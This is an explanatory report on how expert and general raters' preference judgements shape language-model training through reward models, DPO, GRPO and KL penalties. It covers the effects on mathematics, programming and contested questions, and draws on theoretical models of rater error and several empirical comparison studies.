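# Expert and general rater feedback in language-model training: effects on mathematics, programming and contested questions

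## How a rater's judgement becomes a training signal

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the predictor into an assistant. In some of this training, the model learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. Another part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters compare answers that models wrote, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose.

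A general rater, usually a crowdworker or ordinary user, judges answers without special training in the subject. An expert rater has a degree, a licence or work experience in the field. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring specialists even when they had the strongest models to do the rating for them. Specialists cost more, so it matters whether their judgements train better models on mathematics and programming, where anyone can check the result. Another concern is that training a model toward the opinion of experts or official bodies might make its answers worse, or more alike, on questions where informed people disagree. Both effects depend on how training uses the raters' judgements.

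### One judgement, step by step

Preference data record which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to collect them. Three to five people independently compare two models' answers to a prompt, such as a question about why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator. Each rater picks one of six verdicts, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Raters cannot declare a tie, but they can mark both answers invalid. The researchers keep the three verdicts closest together, average them and round the result, so verdicts of −1, 2, 2 and 3 become 2, meaning the second answer is better.

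A few tens of thousands of comparisons cannot cover everything a model might write. Developers therefore use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number, and which can score any answer at all. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

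P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function converts the gap between the reward model's scores for answers A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores one point above B and the rater chose A, the correction is small. If the rater chose B, it is nearly three times as large.

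The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores, so a high score means only that an answer is better than the alternatives. If both answers to an integral are wrong, the rater still picks one and the reward model still learns to favour it. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that the chosen answer is often not correct. The formula also has no term for who the rater was, so a cardiologist's choice has the same effect as a crowdworker's unless the developer weights them by hand. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets out the underlying assumption that each pair of answers has one fixed probability that the first will be preferred, and that disagreement between raters is noise around it.

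The last step trains the policy, the language model that people will actually use. It writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in its standard form:

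maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy, and π_ref the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how heavily the formula penalises that movement. In practice, each answer loses β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it has become. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy now gives ten times as often as at the start loses 0.23 points, so it has to score at least that much better to offset the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A small β weakens the penalty and can let the policy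 turn a 73% preference into a near-certain choice.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that paper introduced, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the best policy's probability for each answer is exactly the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula gives an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the policy's probability over the reference model's, plus a term common to every answer to that prompt. The common term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, which is all the Bradley–Terry model uses. Developers can therefore collect comparisons from raters as before and fit the policy to them directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one relative to the reference model.

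The choice between the two methods seems to matter less than the choice of comparison data. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. Its average score across 11 benchmarks ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before DPO. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added 0.7 points on average.

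### Who the raters are

The first large public datasets relied on lightly supervised crowdworkers and volunteers. Developers also began using trained generalists. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. They wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, about 200 raters in the United States worked from written definitions and annotated examples, and at least two people reviewed every rating.

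Its 2025 successor added specialists. Wang and colleagues required raters to have a degree in a relevant subject for the science and mathematics portion, and work experience in software engineering for the programming portion. General raters judged 18,638 of the 40,476 comparisons, science and mathematics specialists judged 4,918, and programmers judged 8,857. People fluent in languages other than English judged the rest. They also met a stricter requirement than the general raters, although fluency is not expertise in a subject.

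Users rate answers as well. Some products show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Others offer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which rates a single answer and so must be converted to fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on public votes can change a model in ways its developer would not choose. When Ivison and colleagues trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. They suspect that visitors tended to prefer more toxic answers, though visitors also wrote the prompts.

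Finally, a language model can replace the human rater. This is cheap, and in the same comparison the best average came from UltraFeedback, a dataset judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 picked the better answer in 86.0% of cases on a standard test of reward models, well below the scores of the leading reward models trained on careful human ratings, and it is known to favour its own answers. Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows what mix of human and model judgements was used to train the latest systems.

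### Three kinds of question

How much this matters depends on the question. For example, a short program can confirm that the integral of x² from 0 to 1 is 1/3. A task whose answer a procedure can check is called a verifiable task. For these tasks, a developer can replace the rater with a verifiable reward, a training score that comes from the procedure. Developers can also build preference data without a rater by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

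No program checks a treatment plan for a patient with heart failure and failing kidneys, though the plan can be plainly wrong, for instance if it includes a dose that damaged kidneys cannot clear. Someone with medical training has to read it, and a general rater may well prefer the more fluent of two plans. One would expect expert raters to be worth their cost here. The best-documented public dataset of specialist preferences provides little evidence on this, because Wang and colleagues told its raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

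Whether a country should decriminalise drug possession is a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is incomplete, because their values differ, or both. There may still be an institutional consensus, meaning a position that professional bodies, official agencies or most specialists in a field state as theirs. A rater can reward an answer for agreeing with that position or for setting out the disagreement fairly, and the preference data has the same form either way. Preferences came into use largely for cases like this. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that developers use them "when there is no right answer".

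### What a rater is there to do

Whether an expert is the right rater depends on the role the developer wants the rater to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, which most published pipelines leave unstated. A rater can be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to decide. The designers may then overrule any rating they disagree with. A rater can also be a source of evidence, supplying information the designers lack, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or a rater can be an authority who, as a member of the public the system will affect, is entitled to help settle how it behaves.

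| Role | Who qualifies | Suitable check on the ratings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who reproduce the designers' verdicts | Match with the designers' own labels | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Agreement among raters | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither of the above; disagreement is part of the finding | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? |
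| Authority | A random or representative group of the public | Neither of the above | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? |

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff at 75%. That test is sensible if raters serve as an extension of the researchers, but poor if their judgements serve as evidence, since a physician who disagreed with the researchers on a third of the items would fall below the cutoff even if the physician was right each time. Agreement among raters has a weakness too, including in the role where Coyne accepts it. It exposes random error, the independent mistakes that cancel as judgements accumulate, but not systematic error, such as a shared liking for long or confident answers.

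Coyne argues that raters can have authority even though the company hires them, instructs them and decides how to count their votes. He compares them to agencies that governments set up and then agree to be bound by. He grants that a lone rater has no such authority. A group gains it only if it is random or representative and the developer accepts in advance that its verdicts will count. Removing members for disagreeing with the designers would destroy that authority.

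For the integral and the treatment plan, raters' judgements serve as evidence about facts, and competence is what qualifies a rater. Drug policy is harder to classify. Coyne would not treat judgements as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, but most contested questions have parts that such a standard does settle. An epidemiologist can judge a claim about overdose deaths after a change in the law better than a passer-by can, but has no special right to decide how much personal liberty is worth against those deaths. A single overall preference combines the two judgements, and Coyne recommends collecting them separately, from different raters under different rules.

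### What else changes when the raters change

A fair test of expert raters would change only the raters. Projects that bring in specialists usually change much else as well. The 2025 NVIDIA dataset, which is more openly documented than most, is an example.

Specialist raters get questions in their specialty, so they seldom judge the same answers as general raters. Wang and colleagues drew the general and scientific prompts from one collection of user conversations and the programming prompts from another, older one. The raters' countries also differed. Americans made up 57% of the general group and 59% of the scientific group, but only 25% of the programmers, 20% of whom were in India and 15% in Egypt. The general and scientific groups are therefore the most closely matched in the dataset, although they worked on different topics.

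Guidelines often change along with the prompts. The programmers were told to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained on their choices therefore learns from these instructions as well as from their skill, and may score lower on a test that only checks whether code runs correctly. Habits that a vendor teaches its raters can also affect the reward model. Raters from one contractor, Scale AI, gave more emphatic verdicts than those from another, Translated, and the researchers suspected that the vendor's training of its raters was one cause. They weighted each comparison in the reward model's training by the strength of its verdict, so an emphatic group had more influence than a cautious one.

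Scale AI sets its pay rates partly by skill and partly by the local cost of living, so a fixed budget buys fewer expert judgements than general ones. Comparing the two groups at equal cost is therefore different from comparing them at equal numbers of judgements. Differences in the time allowed can also make the groups harder to distinguish. The NVIDIA raters could search the web and had to write 50 to 250 words justifying the helpfulness score of each answer. A general rater working this way may catch errors that a hurried specialist misses, and both work very differently from a user who just taps a thumbs-up.

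Filtering is the last step and may change the data most. In the 2024 dataset, Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of the tasks because even the three closest verdicts were too far apart, and another 22% because the average verdict was zero. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After similar filtering, agreement in the general and scientific portions of the 2025 dataset was 0.896 and 0.894. These figures cannot show whether experts agree with each other more than general raters do, because filtering had already removed much of the disagreement. On a contested question, that disagreement is itself the finding, and the same filtering would remove it. Dropping raters instead of tasks can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed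 the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Outsiders can rarely correct for these differences afterwards. A typical preference dataset contains the prompts, the answers and the raters' choices. It usually omits what each rater had seen before, and rater identities are unreliable or missing, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Developers' reports do not supply this information either. Meta described how it screened labellers for its Llama 2 models on grammar, reading comprehension and sensitive topics, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of such disclosures, found no account of how many labellers there were or who they were.

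## What theory predicts about rater error and rater disagreement

Outsiders can rarely use published datasets to separate the effect of the raters from the effects of other things that changed with them, such as the prompts, guidelines and filtering. A mathematical model of training can hold those fixed and vary only how often raters err or how much they disagree. Its predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions, which differ between questions with a right answer and questions without one.

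### Random error and shared error

Suppose one of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct, and a rater picks the wrong one with probability p. If a vote for the correct answer counts as +1 and a vote for the wrong one as −1, the average vote is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flips a coin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater as someone who judges some comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful judgement always finds the correct answer, 1 − 2p is also the share of comparisons that the rater judges carefully. A rater who is right 65% of the time therefore judges 30% of comparisons carefully, and one who is right 90% of the time judges 80% carefully.

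A reward model has to estimate this average from noisy individual votes. The noise in an average of n votes is proportional to 1/√n, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many votes to detect. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2p)². Compared with a perfect rater, the 65% rater must supply 11.1 times as many labels and the 90% rater 1.6 times as many, so about seven labels from the first are as informative as one from the second. A developer could therefore pay the better rater up to seven times as much per judgement. Liu and colleagues report that error rates exceed 20% in many preference datasets. An error rate of 20% multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.8.

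The seven-to-one rate applies when a reward model is learning a weak pattern from many different comparisons, for instance that solutions which check their units tend to be correct. Most of the variation in the ratings then comes from other differences between the answers and is about the same for both raters. Settling a single question by vote takes more raters. The majority of seven independent raters who are each right 65% of the time is right about 80% of the time, and it takes 17 such raters to match one who is right 90% of the time.

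All of this assumes random error. If a wrong answer is persuasive, such as a proof with a well-hidden division by zero, each rater might be only 35% likely to reject it. A majority of seven would then be right about 20% of the time, and adding raters would lower that figure. With 101 raters, the majority is right 99.9% of the time if each is 65% reliable, but only 0.1% of the time if each is 35% reliable. When error is systematic in this way, a larger dataset only makes the reward model learn the error more precisely.

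Agreement between raters does not show whether they are usually right. Two independent raters who are each correct 65% of the time agree on 54.5% of comparisons, and so do two who are each correct 35% of the time. Liu and colleagues propose checking each rater's consistency instead of comparing raters with an expert, partly because preference data have no true labels. This check can expose raters who choose at random, but it would miss a rater who falls for the hidden division by zero every time, because that rater's answers are consistent.

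The case for experts therefore depends on which mistakes they avoid. If they are only more attentive, a developer can get the same accuracy by hiring more general raters. If they are right 90% of the time where general raters are right 35% of the time, no number of general raters can match them by majority vote. In a mixed pool, the correct answer would win a majority only if experts cast more than 27% of the votes on such questions. Experts can also share mistakes, especially if they learned from the same textbooks, and adding more experts would not correct those mistakes.

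### Flipped rewards in group-based training

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks often dispenses with pairwise comparisons. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and each answer receives a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm then converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

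Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, work out what happens when an error flips every reward in the group. Each reward r becomes 1 − r, so the four rewards are now 0, 1, 1 and 1. The mean moves to 0.75 and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If such a flip happens with probability p, and A stands for the correct advantages, the expected advantages are

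(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

For a given policy and group of answers, the basic update is proportional to the advantages, so on average it shrinks by the same factor. If one group in ten is flipped, the average update is 80% of its full size and still points in the right direction. The average update is zero at p = 0.5 and reverses direction above that.

Errors that affect individual answers are harder to analyse than whole-group flips. At an error rate of p, both turn a reward of r into p + (1 − 2p)r on average, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, which include the errors. If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, and flipping the whole group leaves them at zero. But if a single error turns the rewards of four correct answers into 1, 1, 1 and 0, the answer marked wrong receives an advantage of −1.73. With 16 answers per prompt, the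 number Plesner and colleagues used, and an error rate of 10%, more than four in five all-correct groups would contain at least one such error. These penalties cancel over many groups, but they add random variation that whole-group flips do not.

Even when errors affect whole groups, the error rate alone does not determine the signal. Suppose that all passes become failures in 10% of groups and that, independently, all failures become passes in 10% of groups. The advantages are then unchanged in 81% of groups, reversed in 1%, and zero in the other 18%, where all rewards are identical. The average is again 0.8A, but flipping every reward in 10% of groups would give the same average while reversing the advantages in 10% of groups rather than 1%.

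Plesner and colleagues describe several limits to the 1 − 2p result. GRPO clips its objective to discourage large changes in the probability of any one token (a word or part of a word), and the scaling fails once a change passes the clipping threshold. The Adam optimiser rescales each step using recent steps, so the change in the model is no longer proportional to the advantages. Their set-up also gave any answer without a code block a fixed penalty of −0.25 that errors never flipped, so some signal remained even at p = 0.5.

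The most serious limit is that these studies drew new errors each time a prompt was repeated. A faulty unit test or a rater's misconception produces the same error every time, and repeated training reinforces it. Real mistakes also seldom reverse the rewards for a whole group of answers. A wrong answer key comes close, but it fails the correct answers without passing all the incorrect ones. Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards in mathematics have had conflicting results.

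### Raters who are reliable on part of a task

A rater's error rate also depends on the question. A contract lawyer may be reliable on a liability clause and no better than chance on the tax calculation below it. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. Reliability varies both between raters and between questions, and the training algorithm does not know who is reliable on what. They model it by adding a factor b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

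P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the true quality of an answer, and b depends on both the rater and the pair of answers. If A is better by one point, a rater picks it 50% of the time when b = 0, 73% when b = 1 and 95% when b = 3. Standard training uses a single b for everyone.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much the choice of teacher matters on two simulated control tasks, using four simulated teachers who specialised in different situations. When the algorithm sent each comparison to a random teacher, the trained system scored 396 at balancing a pole on a cart and 259 at making a two-legged figure walk. Sending each comparison to the teacher most reliable on it raised the scores to 756 and 890. The walking result is more certain because the balancing scores varied widely over the five runs. However, the algorithm knew every teacher's true b, which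 no developer knows for real people. NVIDIA sends programming prompts to programmers, a crude version of this method that uses work experience in place of b.

Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's specialism. The equivalent for language models would be a pair in which one answer contains a legal error and the other a tax error. To avoid such comparisons, Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar items. The walking score rose to 950, but the balancing score fell to 580, possibly because similar pairs gave the reward model little information. When they favoured similar pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the scores were 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

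Reliable raters also tend to be expensive. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) takes their fees into account. At each step, the system either acts on its current estimate of what people want or pays a chosen teacher (a rater) to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead, weighing what it would learn from an answer against the fee and the delay. On a simulated problem of recommending research papers, this approach beat methods that gathered feedback for a fixed period first, and choosing a particular teacher beat asking teachers in general.

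A less reliable teacher can be the better choice, even when both cost the same. A teacher who never errs reveals which of two items is better but not by how much. If a teacher errs more often on close calls, the error rate over many comparisons reveals the size of the difference, which a system needs to know when choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing, and that there are few enough items to calculate the consequences of each judgement exactly. A language model can write too many answers for such a calculation, and its raters may well want different things.

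### Estimating reliability from the labels

Developers can also collect the labels first and work out afterwards whom to trust. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, build the idea into the training of a language model that chooses among K fixed options. They assume that rater i gives

P(label y) = β_i · P_model(y) + (1 − β_i) / K

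where P_model(y) is the probability that the language model gives to option y. The rater's expertise β_i, which has nothing to do with the KL weight β, runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for complete reliability. Training adjusts the model and every β_i together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. A rater whose labels fit what the model has learned from everyone gains expertise, and that rater's later labels count for more. Suppose there are four options and a rater chooses one to which the model gives a probability of 3%. If the rater's expertise is 0.9, the label pushes the model toward that option about 40 times as hard as it would if the expertise were 0.1.

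The method needs only the labels and a record of who gave each one. On three collections of real crowd labels, two from Wikipedia discussions and one from film reviews, it gave the best results in all 12 configurations, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The researchers built the training pools from the raters who agreed most and least with the reference labels, which favours a method that distinguishes good raters from bad ones. With simulated raters on multiple-choice questions, it beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average.

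Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested errors that were predictable instead of random, and the method still helped. But each simulated rater had a separate pattern of mistakes, so the raters did not all choose the same wrong answer. If most raters made the same mistake, the model would probably learn it and treat the few who didn't as less reliable. REALM also works on fixed categories, so it would need changes to handle preference data, which often lacks rater identities.

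Ghiasvand and colleagues intend the method for cases with a correct reference label. Contested questions have no such label, and the same calculation would treat a rater who consistently disagrees with the others as unreliable.

### A 60/40 question under different KL weights

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of decriminalising drug possession and 40% prefer an answer against it. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit this split differ by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.41. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), with r its score and β once again the KL weight. Dividing one answer's probability by the other's gives a simple rule:

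odds after training = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, a policy trained with a KL weight of 1 reproduces the raters' split exactly. With a weight of 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority answer are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives that answer 98% of the time.

| Raters' split | Score gap | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
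|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 51/49 | 52/48 | 60/40 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 75/25 | 90/10 | 99.998/0.002 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 90/10 | 99/1 | Minority answer about once in 3.5 billion |

If specialists who split 90/10 replace general raters who split 60/40 in favor of the same answer, a policy trained with a KL weight of 1 also moves from 60/40 to 90/10. With a KL weight of 0.1, the policy already gave that answer 98% of the time under the general raters, so the specialists can change little. With a small KL weight, the choice of raters therefore matters mostly when it changes which position gets the majority.

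Majority voting widens the split further. If five raters judge each comparison and the developer records only the majority verdict, a 60/40 split in the rater population becomes 68/32 in the data. At a KL weight of 0.1, the minority answer then appears about once in 2,100 attempts instead of once in 59.

### How the starting model and the KL penalty narrow answers

No reference model is perfectly balanced. Suppose it gives the answer in favour of decriminalisation only 10% of the time. A large KL weight preserves this bias. At a weight of 1, the starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, so the policy gives that answer only 14% of the time, even though 60% of raters prefer it. A small weight exaggerates the majority's preference, and at 0.1 the policy gives the answer 87% of the time.

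Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's bias persists even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model gives one of two answers practically no chance, the trained policy also almost never produces it, however many raters like it. This cause is separate from a small KL weight and may be common. When they sampled pairs of answers from Meta's Llama-2-7B, the model's own probabilities usually favoured one answer almost completely, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may explain part of this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers usually have much lower probabilities.

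Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers, which in theory reproduces the raters' split from any starting point. Applying the bonus directly made a small model produce unreadable text, perhaps because most possible strings of tokens are meaningless. They therefore applied it only to answers that were reasonably likely under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and by 41% for the smaller model.

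Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing one or a few kinds of answer when several would do. The odds rule shows how the training objective itself can cause this, which fits the title of a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. At a KL weight of 0.1, the ideal policy in the 60/40 example is 98/2, so a flawless training run would end there. The objective also does not even out equally good answers. If two correct proofs earn the same reward and the reference model gives one nine times as often as the other, the ideal policy keeps the odds at nine to one for every KL weight.

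*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability under the optimal policy. This only seems to contradict the previous result, because a probability of one in 3.5 billion is still nonzero. A user who asked the question a few hundred times would almost certainly never see that answer.

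*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another cause of collapse, which applies when a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of answers. Suppose a problem has two equally common kinds of correct solution and the KL weight is 0.01. Dropping one kind adds a penalty of 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 points. If specialising in the other kind makes the model correct one percentage point more often, it gains 0.01 points, so the narrower model scores higher overall and training moves towards it. The paper treats this as a qualitative prediction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that similar narrowing also occurs outside language models.

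### Hidden groups among raters

The 60/40 example has only two answers and one group of raters. With more answers or groups, even the ranking of answers can be surprising. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but is not in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions. They proved that a reward model trained on judgements affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

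Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to B by 60% of raters and to C by 60%, an average of 60%. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by 100%, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The raters who prefer A could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters a reason to misreport their views.

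Comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions assistant learns from users who mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users are wealthy and lose one unit of benefit from the information, while the others gain ten, including it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the trained assistant omits it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. But when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches average benefit.

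They also offer a way to detect hidden context, by training the reward model to output a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness judgements alone, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness judgements alone, and 53% when it was trained on both without labels to distinguish them. A wide range of scores is a warning that context is missing, but it cannot show whether the raters made mistakes or wanted different things.

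*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models, so that the share of them preferring an answer matches the share of raters who do. Developers would train a separate policy on each reward model, and a system could sample among the policies or present several views together. On the 60/40 question, policies that each always gave one answer could together reproduce the split, whatever the KL weight. A small number of reward models is enough for an approximate match, but they need not correspond to real groups of people. If half the raters favour decriminalisation and half favour a higher minimum wage, those figures do not show whether the same raters favour both. A developer who wants to know whether specialists and the public disagree has to record who gave each judgement.

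### Assumptions that fail in practice

The odds rule assumes that the score gap between two answers to a question reflects how raters split on that question. But reward models learn from tens of thousands of unrelated prompts, which will not include most of the contested questions users ask. The gap between two answers on drug policy may therefore reflect a general preference for confident or detailed writing more than anyone's view of drugs. The Borda result is similarly idealised, since it assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

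The effect of a KL weight of 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all the scores changes the ideal policy in the same way as halving the weight. Published weights are therefore hard to compare unless developers also report that scale. Some developers use no KL penalty, as Plesner and colleagues did in their programming experiments. The ideal policy would then give only the highest-scoring answer, even if raters had split 51/49. Training usually stops well before it reaches the ideal policy, which preserves some variety that would otherwise be lost. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias without eliminating it.

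The largest simplification may be the set of answers considered. A model asked about decriminalisation can also set out the evidence and values on each side, and raters on both sides may prefer that to an argument for the position they reject. If this balanced answer scored highest, a model trained with a small KL weight would give it almost every time. Its answers would be nearly identical, but each would still contain both positions.

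## Experts and general raters judging the same answers

Researchers can measure how much experts and general raters differ by showing both groups the same answers to the same prompts, although pay, instructions and the rating scale may still vary between the groups. One of the studies below trained a small model to predict experts' scores, but none used the judgements to train a model that writes answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about training.

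### Trained annotators and the public

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups judge the same 209 pairs of answers. One group was highly educated staff who had gone through several rounds of annotation training, and the other was annotators hired from the general public. A 13-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan wrote the answers in response to prompts that included general knowledge, logic, tables and mathematics. Each group rated the first answer in a pair as better than, worse than or as good as the second.

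The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. So about five in six disagreements were over whether the answers differed in quality.

The paper's main text calls the trained staff "domain experts", but its appendix mentions no qualifications in any subject. So the comparison is between two kinds of general rater, and it shows the effect of annotation training. It cannot show which group was right, even on the mathematics, because the researchers compared the groups' judgments only with each other.

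Without the ties, agreement rises to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must still involve a tie from one group. If the staff were always right, all these ties came from the public, and members of the public would choose at random when forced to pick, the public's error rate would be about 15%. By the 1/(1 − 2p)² rule, a developer would then need about twice as many labels from the public as from the staff. Using the public may well still be cheaper, provided the errors are random.

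The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, most of which they had picked because the trained staff and the public disagreed. GPT-4 agreed with the staff on 64% of them and with the public on 44%, which suggests that it tended to side with the staff when the two groups split. The 64% is not comparable with the public's 70% agreement with the staff on the full sample, because the public must have matched the staff much less often on pairs chosen for disagreement. The main text nonetheless sets the two figures side by side, as if AI raters matched the staff less well than the public did.

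### Advice that users cannot easily check

Subject knowledge matters more when a wrong answer can hurt someone who cannot spot the mistake. In technology-facilitated abuse, a partner uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass someone. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, put survivors' questions to four chatbots: the general models GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, which were built for survivors.

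Two researchers, from a team that includes people who work directly with survivors, rated 268 answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. They checked each answer against guidance from organisations that support survivors or from the makers of the relevant technology. They judged 86% of the answers inadequate on at least one of these criteria.

The team then asked 114 survivors to rate the four chatbots' answers to 45 questions on how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Three or four survivors rated each answer. Their ratings of the 22 answers the researchers had judged perfect did not differ significantly from their ratings of the rest.

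That result is weak evidence that users cannot recognise good advice. With only 22 answers, a real difference could easily go undetected. The scales also differed, because the researchers judged whether the advice was right and the survivors judged whether they could act on it. Getting a separate phone plan may be sound advice, but one survivor pointed out that it would be hard with a spouse who pays the bills and would want to know why.

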